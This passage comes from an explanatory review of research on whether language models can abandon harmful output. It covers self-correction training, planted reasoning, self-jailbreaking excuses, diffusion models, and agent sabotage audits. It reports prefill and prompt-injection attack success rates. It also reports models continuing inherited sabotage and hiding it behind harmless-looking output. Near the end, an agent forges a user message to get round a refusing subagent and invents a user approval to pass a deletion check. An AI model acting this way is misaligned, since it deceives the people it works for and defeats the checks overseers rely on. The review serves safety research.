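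The original study missed this because it measured usefulness with two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, and its data included training problems from both. Good scores on those sets were weak evidence that the model was still good at anything else.

To build the new data, called BSAFE+, the researchers first had the model they were going to train answer real chat requests. They then inserted a harmful passage into each good answer where it fitted the surrounding text. The original answer shows exactly where the harmful passage begins and how the text should continue, in the model's own style. A model trained on this data won 49.4% of comparisons with the standard model.

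They also shortened the correction. The model writes one marker that names the type of violation and another that gives the number of tokens to delete, then continues with safe text. Software removes that many tokens from what the user sees. The paper's formula for the training examples leaves the harmful passage out of the model's input. This is presumably a mistake, since a model trained that way would learn to write the deletion markers before it had written anything harmful.

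After training on 300,000 such examples, the model moves on to reinforcement learning, where it writes its own answers and another language model, the critic, looks for violations. The rewards are as follows:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without stepping back | +1 |
| Writes a violation and doesn't step back | −1 |
| Steps back when nothing was wrong | −0.5 |
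| Steps back from a violation and produces a safe, useful answer | +1 |
| Steps back from a violation, but the result is unsafe, incoherent or unhelpful | −0.2 |

We can work out from these numbers when stepping back is worthwhile. Suppose a passage has probability $q$ of being a violation, the rest of the answer is safe, and every necessary correction succeeds. The expected rewards are

$$\text{step back: } q - 0.5(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{carry on: } -q + (1-q)$$

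They are equal when $q$ is 3/7, or about 43%. The model should therefore delete text only when there is a fair amount of doubt about it, which ought to limit needless corrections. An answer with a successfully corrected violation also earns the same reward as one that never contained a violation, so the only reason to avoid the violation in the first place is that the correction might fail.

### What a model learns from its own errors

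Sel and colleagues tested five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models on harmful requests, and on answers where somebody had inserted harmful text partway through. These are the ranges of harmful-response rates:

| Training | Harmful text inserted | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Reinforcement learning without stepping back | 61–72% | 22–25% |
| Stepping back, learned from examples | 3–6% | 14–17% |
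| Stepping back, learned from examples and live errors | 3–7% | 1–2% |

Examples with inserted harmful text were enough to teach the models to handle such insertions, but they helped much less when a model wrote the harmful text itself. Practice on the model's own errors nearly solved that problem, while making almost no difference to how the models handled inserted text. The models had plenty of errors to learn from, because they still answered 14% to 17% of the harmful requests harmfully after learning from the examples. A model that already refused almost everything would have had far fewer errors to learn from.

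Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also makes the model less likely to write harmful text in the first place, but one of their experiments suggests that this effect is small. When they blocked the markers that let the trained model step back, its harmful-response rate rose from 1% to 18%, close to the 22% for reinforcement learning without stepping back. When they blocked the markers only in the middle of answers, the rate was 7%. Most of the safety therefore came from corrections, as we would expect from a reward that treats corrected and clean answers alike.

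The method also protected models against attacks that were not used in training. On one set of harmful requests, GCG succeeded 65.6% of the time against ordinary models and 4.7% of the time against models trained with the method. Adapting the attack to suppress the markers did not raise the 4.7% figure. Even with a critic that was right 82% of the time instead of about 98%, only 2% to 4% of the models' own answers were harmful.

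### One bad sentence in a long answer

Suppose a user asks how a good leader operates. The model writes 400 tokens of sound advice and then a 10-token sentence that insults women, with another 200 tokens of advice still to come. If it had written a harmless sentence of the same length instead, the answer would have been 610 tokens long. The methods handle the mistake like this:

| | Full reset | Span replacement | Stepping back |
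|---|---|---|---|
| What the model writes next | Reset token, then the whole answer again | Marker, the insult again, marker, a new sentence, the remaining advice | Two markers, a new sentence, the remaining advice |
| Extra tokens | 411 | 22 | 12 |
| Copies of the insult in the model's context | One | Two | One |
| What a live reader sees if the software holds back the last 10 tokens | 400 good tokens disappear and a new answer begins | A short pause, then the answer continues | A short pause, then the answer continues |

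If the software shows every token immediately, the user reads the insult before any of the methods can remove it. Holding back a few tokens prevents this only if the harmful passage fits within those tokens. To hide a full reset, the software must hold back the entire answer.

Longer corrections make the reader wait longer. According to Sel and colleagues, stepping back saves an average of about 73 tokens per corrected answer compared with span replacement, or roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted service. At that speed, the 12 extra tokens in the example would take about half a second and the 411 would take 14 to 20 seconds. However, a model that steps back has to count correctly, while repeating the bad sentence identifies exactly what to remove.

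The reset token is also poorly suited to this example, because its training taught models to abandon unsafe answers, mostly to harmful requests. That training did not show them how to rewrite a long, useful answer after one lapse.

None of the three methods removes the insult from what the model reads. Zhang and colleagues say that the unsafe text stays in the context window. The paper on stepping back says that the model doesn't return its KV cache to an earlier point. The paper on span replacement describes reverting to a safer state, but it mentions no step that removes text, and the model writes the insult a second time. The abandoned sentence could therefore influence later text, as the deer sentence did. None of the papers tests for this by comparing its method with one that deletes the passage.

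### Would it help to delete the text from the model too?

Real deletion is technically easy in an ordinary language model. Later text never alters the stored states of earlier tokens, so the software can delete everything from the harmful sentence onwards, as long as it deletes the stored states as well as the words.

*Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested what happens when an application deletes a rejected passage from its written record but keeps the KV cache. Across seven open models, the deleted passage changed a later decision in 25 of 63 tests, the same 25 as when the passage was left in place. Rebuilding the cache without the passage removed the effect in every case.

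Actually deleting the harmful beginning puts the model back where it was just before the mistake. If the model always picks the most likely token, it will write the same bad sentence again. If it samples tokens at random, the sentence is as likely as it was the first time. Something else has to change, and in the methods above, that is the addition of the marker and the abandoned text.

In one of the reset experiments, the researchers let the ordinary models answer each request twice, starting afresh each time, and kept the safer answer, as a service might do if an outside filter halted the first attempt. The answers they kept were still less safe than single answers from the models with a reset token, even though those models' unsafe starts remained in their context.

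For Llama, this means that both attempts were unsafe for more than 2.8% of requests. If the second attempt had been unsafe 14.4% of the time regardless of the first, the figure would have been about 2.1% (14.4% of 14.4%), so failures must have tended to recur on the same requests. The models with the reset token were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that keeping the unsafe text helps. It does show that deleting an unsafe answer isn't enough to prevent another one.

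### Models that don't write from left to right

Diffusion language models can help test whether writing from left to right is what keeps models from turning back from a harmful answer. They start with blank or random tokens and fill in or change many positions over a series of steps, using the context on both sides. They could in principle revise the start of an answer after generating later parts.

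In practice, most diffusion language models can't change tokens they have already filled in. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the common masked type starts with blanks and keeps each token it fills in. Some versions can blank out finished tokens and predict them again. In the uniform-state type, any token can change at any step.

Masked models commit early too. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, planted a phrase agreeing to help at different places in an otherwise blank answer. The harmful-response rates of two aligned models were:

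| Position of the planted phrase | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No planted phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Start of the answer | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| A quarter of the way through | 51.1% | 20.5% |
| Halfway | 38.3% | 5.1% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 29.7% | 5.1% |

The start of the answer still mattered most, even though these models don't have to write it first. In LLaDA, a phrase near the end also had a large effect, because the model could use it while filling in everything before it, which a left-to-right model can't do.

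The models often came close to refusing. LLaDA predicted refusal words at some point in 98% of its unsafe answers, but fixed them in the text in only 4.1%. Wang and colleagues found that these predictions were weaker and faded sooner than those in safe answers.

Some evidence suggests that the gradual process helps. In *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a masked diffusion model under attack often predicted words such as "Sure" in early steps but ended with a refusal. The GCG attack succeeded only 16% of the time, compared with about 50% in earlier work on a left-to-right Llama model. However, they made the diffusion model write from left to right in this test, so its ability to fill in words in any order can't explain the result. It may have dropped "Sure" because the word was still only a prediction.

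Blanking out finished text deletes it, because the model can no longer read it. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) uses a probe to check the first 32 tokens of an answer. If they look unsafe, the system blanks them along with 80% of the user's prompt, then steers the model's internal states towards a refusal as the model fills in the blanks. On one set of requests with a planted beginning, this reduced LLaDA's harmful-response rate from 32.7% to 0.7%. Against an attack designed for diffusion models, the rate fell only from 85.5% to 63.4%.

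*DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) also blanks out unsafe passages, and it makes the deleted words less likely on the second attempt. Together with extra randomness in the early steps, this reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 47.9% to 14.7%. Both defences combine deletion with a step that stops the model from repeating itself, so neither result shows what deletion achieves alone.

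A low attack success rate can also hide damage to the text. When Yusuf and colleagues tested DiffuGuard on Dream, an attack's success rate fell from 82.0% to 33.3% according to one judge, but another judge rated 84.0% of the answers unsafe, slightly more than before. The answers also became so unnatural that their perplexity, a measure of how badly another language model predicts a text, rose from 11 to 537.

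Uniform-state models come closest to a fair test, because they can always change any word they have written. When Yusuf and colleagues gave one such model, UDLM, the beginnings of toxic texts, 68.5% of its continuations were unsafe. Their method for steering it away from unsafe examples reduced this to 45.9%. Being able to change every word evidently did not lead UDLM to change the harmful ones. However, the test measured how the model continued toxic text rather than whether it refused requests, so it is weak evidence of how an aligned model of this type would behave.

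Google's DiffusionGemma can also revise any of the 256 tokens it is working on, according to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*. Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* says that the model can fix an earlier mistake when its confidence in a token drops. That should help with a wrong digit in a Sudoku, which conflicts with the digits around it. But the next step in a set of dangerous instructions may fit the surrounding text perfectly, and then nothing would lower the model's confidence in it.

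## Does reasoning before the answer help a model catch itself?

A reasoning model writes a long "chain of thought" before its answer. Special markers enclose this reasoning, so an application can hide it and show the user only the answer. If the reasoning heads towards a harmful answer and the model then changes course, the user sees an ordinary refusal. Other chat models can't reconsider before they start answering, because their first words are already part of the answer.

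A model can't delete anything it has written in its reasoning, just as it can't delete part of its answer, and all of the reasoning is part of its input when it writes the answer. Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems, where software can check the final answer. These models often write things like "Wait, let me check that", and in Tsui's tests they had little or no blind spot for their own errors.

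### Reasoning that starts in the wrong place

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, planted bad beginnings in models' reasoning about maths, science and programming questions. They used four kinds of text:

- rambling that contains nothing about the problem
- reasoning about a completely different question, such as one on photosynthesis
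- reasoning about a slightly altered question, such as one that asks for $p(6)$ instead of $p(8)$
- reasoning about the right question that contains errors and reaches a wrong answer

The main tests covered five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek had made them by training smaller models on the output of its reasoning model R1. The researchers first showed each model a question with some reasoning and asked whether the reasoning was useful. Most models judged the first three kinds well. They were much worse at spotting incorrect reasoning, which they did less well than solving the same questions from scratch.

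The researchers then planted the same texts at the start of the model's own reasoning and let it continue. Accuracy fell for all four kinds of text, by as much as 92% of its original value. Irrelevant reasoning was among the most damaging, although the large models had recognised it almost perfectly. One possible reason for this gap, as with the self-correction blind spot, is that the recognition test opens a new turn.

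Larger models did worse than smaller ones when the planted text was short. When it was only the first tenth of an irrelevant piece of reasoning, the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures and found that in 28 it had carried on with the wrong question. In 29 of the 30, it had stopped at least once to re-check its work, but only a step within the wrong problem. A "wait" in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model has reconsidered what it is doing.

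Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the planted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when that text was incorrect reasoning or full-length reasoning about an altered question. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy on these two kinds of text. The gain for the other kinds was 2 to 13 points. An instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

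In the safety test, the user asked a harmless question, and the researchers planted a harmful request in the model's reasoning, along with a passage encouraging the model to answer it. The smallest model in each of the three families gave harmful answers least often. When the harmful request came in the user's message instead, the larger DeepSeek models were safer than the smaller ones, so resistance to one kind of attack didn't carry over to the other. The test measures whether harmful text can distract a model from a harmless task, not whether a model can abandon a harmful plan that answers the user's actual request.

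### One wrong step in otherwise good work

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging experiment. Seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a maths problem. Another model then changed a detail, such as an operator or the position of a decimal point, and the original model continued from the altered text. In one problem, overtime paid 1.2 times the normal rate, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the rate given in the problem was 1.2 and corrected the calculation.

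These are the percentages of school maths problems each model solved. In the last column, the altered text came from a different model's solution:

| Model | No error | Error in its own text | Error in another model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
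| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

All seven models corrected some of the errors, but only R1 came close to its normal accuracy. QwQ corrected far fewer errors in text from another model than in its own. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's self-checking depends on the style of the text it is continuing. If so, planted text may understate QwQ's ability to recover, although the researchers warn that inserted errors may be unusually easy to detect.

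The two studies seem to disagree about how well reasoning models recover, but a later study helps explain why. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested nine open reasoning models, including several of the DeepSeek models that had failed badly with planted beginnings. The researchers took reasoning that had led a model to a correct answer, disrupted it at one of five points, and had the same model continue. Most disruptions changed a single step, for example by adding a false fact or replacing the step with text from Wikipedia. In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts, though they did worse when the disruption came early. The study used only problems that every model could solve, which made recovery easier.

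The main difference is that von Recum and colleagues left the model's earlier, correct steps in place, while the planted beginnings replaced the start of the reasoning altogether, which von Recum and colleagues consider less realistic and closer to an attack on the prompt. Their own data also show the weakness. When they inserted unrelated reasoning a tenth of the way into logic problems, adding "Wait" increased the share of problems that the models usually solved by 20.5 percentage points, so without it the models must have failed on at least a fifth of the problems. When they instead inserted a wrong step at the same point, which gave the models something specific to check, "Wait" added less than one point.

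Models seem to recover well from an error when their reasoning also contains correct work that conflicts with it, but poorly when they have written only the bad text. A harmful plan at the start of the reasoning is closer to the second case, because only the request and the model's training can prompt it to change course.

A confident style can evidently also make a model less likely to check itself, even if every step is right. Normally, about 15% of sentences in the reasoning expressed doubt, and this share jumped after most disruptions. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the reasoning without changing its content, the share fell to about 7% and stayed low in what the original model wrote next, and accuracy dropped.

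### When the model supplies the excuse

In all these experiments, someone other than the model wrote the bad reasoning. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied models that turn towards a harmful answer by themselves. They compared aligned chat models with versions trained further on harmless reasoning about maths, science or code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, while the reasoning versions did so for 60% to 95%. The threshold for harm was fairly low, a score of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

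In 20% to 60% of the cases where a model gave a harmful answer, depending on the model, its reasoning contained an excuse that the user had never offered. Asked for a strategy to steal credit card details from a shop's customers, one model called this a serious crime, then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing defences, and helped. Other excuses were that the request was for a story or education.

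The models could still recognise harm. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the model's reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal, but what the model wrote later overrode that judgment. When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether the requests were safe, those models answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time.

Yong and Bach examined the effect of the excuses in 102 cases from one 7-billion-parameter model. They found directions in the model's internal states that track how harmful a request seems and how inclined the model is to comply. After an excuse, the perceived-harm score fell by 2.9 on average and the compliance score rose by 3.1. The researchers then returned to the start of the sentence and had the model rewrite it until it contained no excuse. Both scores barely changed after the new sentence. The preceding text was identical, so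 the difference came from the sentence itself. Pushing the model's states back towards "harmful" after an excuse often led it to refuse.

Just 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety repaired most of the damage. After the researchers retrained the model on these and the same 1,000 science and maths examples, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on maths and science. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse in the reasoning, but the new training had made the model less inclined to comply, so an excuse was no longer enough to change its answer.

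A model can also reason towards a refusal and then not refuse. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's internal states. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed text that closes the reasoning. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

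Cutting the reasoning short made the collapse smaller and refusals more common. Switching off 3% of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, cut the rate of harmful responses to below 10%, so the collapse involves mechanisms that affect the answer. Yong and Bach instead found that perceived harm fell during the reasoning. The two studies measured different signals in partly different models, and both kinds of failure could occur in the same answer.

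### Training a model to overrule its own reasoning

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, showed that the start of a model's reasoning strongly steers its answer, either toward safety or away from it. When they started a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning with the first 200 words from a weakly aligned 1.5-billion-parameter model, the larger model's share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 72% to 35%. When they started the smaller model with the larger one's reasoning, the smaller model's share rose from 14% to 51%.

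RECAP uses reinforcement learning to train a model to continue from planted reasoning that points toward the wrong response. Harmful requests come with reasoning in favor of helping, and harmless requests come with reasoning in favor of refusing. The reward depends on the final answer, so the model usually has to overrule the planted text to earn a high reward. Unlike recovery examples, the planted text comes with no ready-made refusal, so the model has to work out for itself how to change course.

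For each request, the model writes several continuations. The method compares the reward $R_i$ of each one with the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Training makes the tokens of a continuation more likely if $\hat{A}_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. It leaves out the planted tokens, as with recovery examples. When recoveries are rare, each one has a larger effect on training than each harmful continuation. For example, suppose that two of eight continuations end in a refusal and get a reward of 1, while the other six give harmful help and get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $\hat{A}_i$ is about 1.73 for each refusal and about −0.58 for each harmful continuation.

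If all eight continuations fail, RECAP discards the request because there is nothing to compare. It can therefore strengthen recovery only on requests where the model already sometimes recovers.

Peng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that might prompt a needless refusal, and 3,000 maths problems. They compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same data without planted reasoning:

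| Test | Original model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same requests, with planted unsafe reasoning | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers to jailbreak prompts | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpful answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| Competition maths problems solved | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

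Ordinary training made the model safer when it wrote its own reasoning, but the model was still much less safe when someone else planted the beginning of that reasoning. RECAP nearly eliminated this difference and avoided the needless refusals that ordinary training had added. It also helped against jailbreak prompts, so the model had learned more than how to deal with planted text.

The method worked only when the planted reasoning was unsafe. Planting safe reasoning after harmful requests gave worse results than planting nothing, apparently because the model could earn its reward just by continuing that reasoning. Planting unsafe reasoning after every harmful request also gave worse results than planting it after half of them, because the model never practised starting its own reasoning safely.

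One attack replaced all of the model's reasoning and made it go straight to its answer. The model trained with RECAP still answered safely 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after ordinary training. It could not reconsider in its reasoning, so it must have learned to refuse in the answer itself, even when the replaced reasoning led toward a harmful one. When attackers disguised harmful requests as programming tasks, 79% to 85% of answers were safe after RECAP training, compared with 52% to 63% after ordinary training. These improvements are large, but the models were fairly small and started with weak safety training.

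### Planted reasoning in larger models

Evidence about the most capable models is scarce. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, like recent Claude models, don't accept planted beginnings, according to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026). The best available test, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), uses Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, and concerns harmless preferences, such as small independent games versus big-budget ones. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues chose such topics so that they wouldn't mistake a safety refusal for recognition of planted text.

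Researchers first found preferences that Opus 4.5 stated consistently, then planted reasoning that argued for the opposite choice and broke off mid-sentence. The model moved away from the planted choice 48.6% of the time. When asked afterwards, it identified 35% of the planted texts as not its own and never made that claim about text it had written.

In 25% of cases, the model resisted the text without identifying it as foreign, and in 11% it identified the text but had followed it anyway. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether the model recognised the text, while a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it resisted. Wang and colleagues couldn't access the model's real reasoning, so they planted an imitation of it in the visible answer. We also can't infer much from the result about harmful requests, where a model's training to refuse might make it resist more often.

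Open models are worse at recognising changes to their reasoning. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Even after a warning that their reasoning might have been changed, the models were usually only slightly better than chance at telling whether it had. They often failed to notice that the second half of their reasoning was missing. When such models recover from planted reasoning, they probably do so because they object to its content, since they seldom recognise that somebody has altered it.

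### Has the model decided before it starts to reason?

If a model has settled on an answer before it begins to reason, the reasoning gives it little chance to catch itself. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, looked for such early decisions in four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained a probe to predict whether a model would refuse or comply from its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. The first word itself was almost no use for predicting the outcome, but given one case that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time.

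The researchers then kept only the first 20% of a piece of reasoning and generated eight final answers from it. The eight answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. The outcome is therefore predictable from an early point, but the model may still turn back, because a model that always recovered from a bad start would also give eight matching answers.

Two other tests examine the effect of reasoning more directly. Switching reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. Where the outcome did change, no model became both safer and more helpful. Three tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth tended to refuse more of both.

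Ri and colleagues also looked for swings in the reasoning from favouring refusal to favouring compliance, or the other way round. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts contained one. They cut each text just before and just after the swing and generated 100 answers from each version. Between 71% and 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect on the answer. The rest usually moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so real reconsideration occurs but is uncommon.

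Some of the excuses that Yong and Bach found may therefore justify a decision the model has already made. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, saw something similar when they studied how models decide whether to use an external tool. They could often predict the choice before the reasoning started. When they altered the model's internal states to reverse the choice, the reasoning often justified the new one. Yong and Bach did show that an excuse changes a model's internal signals, but their rewriting test didn't measure how often removing the excuse would have changed the final answer.

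Decisions don't always form this early. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that, on questions with checkable answers, models typically commit after a single important step in the reasoning, and that later re-checking hardly changes the answer. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that must choose whether to act or hold back. For the first three quarters of the reasoning, a probe of the model's internal states was little more accurate than one that saw only the text, but it became almost perfectly accurate at the end. A model can often judge a plainly harmful request from the request alone, but reasoning may help more when the harm depends on details the model still has to work out.

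## Do agents abandon harmful work that is already under way?

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks by reading files, running programs and acting on what they find. These actions have effects outside the conversation. If an agent has deleted half the data for an experiment, writing "I should not have done that" doesn't bring the data back. To turn back fully, the agent has to stop doing harm and repair the damage or tell someone about it.

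Harm can also be harder to see in a long task than in a chat. A request for bomb-making instructions is dangerous from its first line, but a long task may be legitimate overall and do harm through one changed setting among hundreds of ordinary steps.

### Taking over a sabotaged task

AI companies use models to help with safety research, and a model that sabotaged this work could make later models less safe without anyone realising. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, tested for this risk. The institute built 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company. The scenarios differ in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether the research threatens the tested model's own continued operation. Language models graded records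 of each agent's actions, and people reviewed them.

In the first test, four Claude models carried out whole tasks by themselves, and none sabotaged the research. The test therefore could not show whether they would stop sabotage once they had begun it. For a second test, the institute had a separate model write realistic sabotage attempts, including the reasoning and the actions. The institute cut these records at various points and gave them to the tested models as the history of the task so far, to see whether they would expose and correct the earlier sabotage or actively continue it.

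| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Reasoning and output disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | – |

The last column covers only cases where a model continued the sabotage and the inherited record contained reasoning about it. A disagreement means the model reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless. If the same shares held for all continued cases, Mythos Preview would have hidden its sabotage in about 4.5% of tests, and the two 4.6 models in at most about 0.3%. UK AISI doesn't know what causes the difference. A person who read only the finished work would probably miss these cases. A monitor that also read the reasoning could catch them.

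A model can stop adding to sabotage and still finish the task without mentioning or repairing the damage. If an earlier step had removed the hardest questions from a safety test, for example, the test would still give a falsely reassuring result. The 93% of cases in which Mythos Preview didn't actively continue may include some like this, so it may have turned back less often than that.

### How far to trust the 7% and the 0%

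The institute gives two reasons to care about a staged situation. Companies may have several models working on the same research, so one could inherit a task that another has sabotaged. A model that continues sabotage might also be more likely to start it in untested situations, though the institute says this link is still unclear.

The models may also have known that they were being tested. When asked, all four could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from records of real use. According to the full paper (Kirk, Souly and colleagues, 2026), Opus 4.7 was notably more likely than the others to raise the possibility of a test without being asked. It was also the only model that never continued the sabotage, so its perfect score is harder to interpret than the other models' scores.

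A model that suspects its environment is fake doesn't always behave better, though. Anthropic used a tool that translates internal states into ordinary language to examine records of an early version of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. In some records, the model seemed to regard its environment as fake but still took an unauthorised action. Mythos Preview may also have thought its environment was fake in some of the cases that make up its 7%, in which case the test would overstate the danger.

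### Planted turns in Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each major model, and recent cards include a score for how a model behaves after planted text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, explains how the score works. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter outside safeguards.

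An investigator model works through about 2,100 scenarios, trying to draw out bad behaviour. It can play the user, invent tool results, rewind the conversation and write turns in the tested model's voice. A judge model then scores the results out of 10 on several dozen dimensions. One dimension, "full-turn prefill susceptibility", covers concerning behaviour after the investigator has added complete harmful turns to the conversation. The judge gives this score only when the investigator has added such turns.

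Most of the experiments on short answers plant an unfinished turn that the model has to continue. When the planted turn is complete, the model instead begins a new one, which is where safety training seems to work best. Anthropic calls planting an unfinished turn the more powerful method.

These are the results for the most recent models in the comparison:

| Model | Overall behaviour in Anthropic's tests | After planted turns |
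|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures | Slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 |
| Mythos 5 (also sold as Fable 5) | Roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 | Worse than Mythos 5.1 |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic's best when it came out | Slightly better than Mythos 5.1 |
| Mythos 5.1 (also sold as Fable 5.1) | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 |

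The first two columns draw on Anthropic's system cards for Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, as well as the newer card. Mythos 5.1 has the same place in both rankings, so much of what the planted turns measure may just be general willingness to cause harm, although Sonnet 5 does not fit this pattern.

We can't compare these scores with the institute's 7%, because they are averages that combine how often a model misbehaves with how badly. Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models, but here that comparison may be unfair to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 and a version of it without safety training played the investigator and wrote the planted turns, so those turns may have resembled Mythos 5's own writing more than that of the other models. That could make it harder for Mythos 5 to disown them.

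In some tests, the investigator also planted text in Mythos 5.1's private reasoning, which customers can't do. Anthropic lists very long tasks and work shared between several models among the audit's possible blind spots. An agent seems most likely to inherit something harmful in these settings.

### When a second model takes over midway

Some unfinished Fable 5.1 conversations already go to another model. If a safety classifier flags a request, the system may pass the conversation to Opus 4.8 (for cybersecurity) or Opus 5 (for biology and AI research). The second model then continues a conversation it didn't write, starting from the request that looked dangerous.

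Anthropic ran a smaller audit of this whole system, using about 720 scenarios. Fable 5.1 with these handovers behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1, whose classifiers could stop a conversation but not hand it to another model. This was because the model that took over from Fable 5.1 answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic adds that this model is less capable, so its help is less useful to someone planning harm. The comparison isn't exact because Mythos 5.1 ran without the cybersecurity classifiers.

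The difference was much larger in tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a file or a web page. In one test with coding agents, a strong automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Without safeguards to detect such attacks, 56.87% of the attempts succeeded, all through replies from the second model, Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. About 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, so the attack must have worked on nearly nine in ten of those. The detection safeguards reduced the overall success rate to 12.80%.

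A test with web-browsing agents gave a similar result. About 16% of the 1,100 attempts involved a handover, and these accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of attempts with a handover and just under 1% of those without one.

These figures don't show that taking over midway makes a model less safe. Opus 4.8 may be easier to attack in general, and the attempts that triggered a classifier may have been unusual. To find out, testers would need to compare how Opus 4.8 handles the same task after a handover and from the beginning. But the results show that a conversation can still become unsafe when a second model finishes it, even if the first model was safe.

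### Harmful courses that the agent began itself

Anthropic also monitors how its staff use its models, which provides a few unstaged examples. Fable 5.1 worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, usually to finish what the user had asked for.

In one case, a user told Fable 5.1 to post a review of some code. Fable 5.1 delegated the job to a subagent, another model working under its direction, which refused because it had no direct instruction from a person. Fable 5.1 correctly identified the reason for the refusal in its reasoning, then started a new subagent and gave it a message that was presented as coming from the user and said the user had written the review. The user had written neither. In another case, a check required the user's approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 supplied a made-up quotation from the user approving it.

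The subagent's refusal was about as clear a signal to reconsider as an agent is likely to get. Fable 5.1 found a way around it, and an automated check blocked the command. Anthropic's monitoring picked out this single case because something had gone wrong, so it doesn't show how often agents stop after such signals.

Agents sometimes abandon harmful work they have begun. During Mythos 5.1's training, a classifier flagged 0.43% of episodes because the model had used or looked for login details it should not have had. These include some in which the model abandoned or corrected the attempt on its own, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

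The tool that translates internal states also found cases where the model had apparently decided on a harmful action before it began reasoning about whether to take it. Ri and colleagues found similar early decisions in smaller models. All the translated states came from an early version of Mythos 5.1, mostly from conversations that monitoring had already flagged, and the translations could be wrong.

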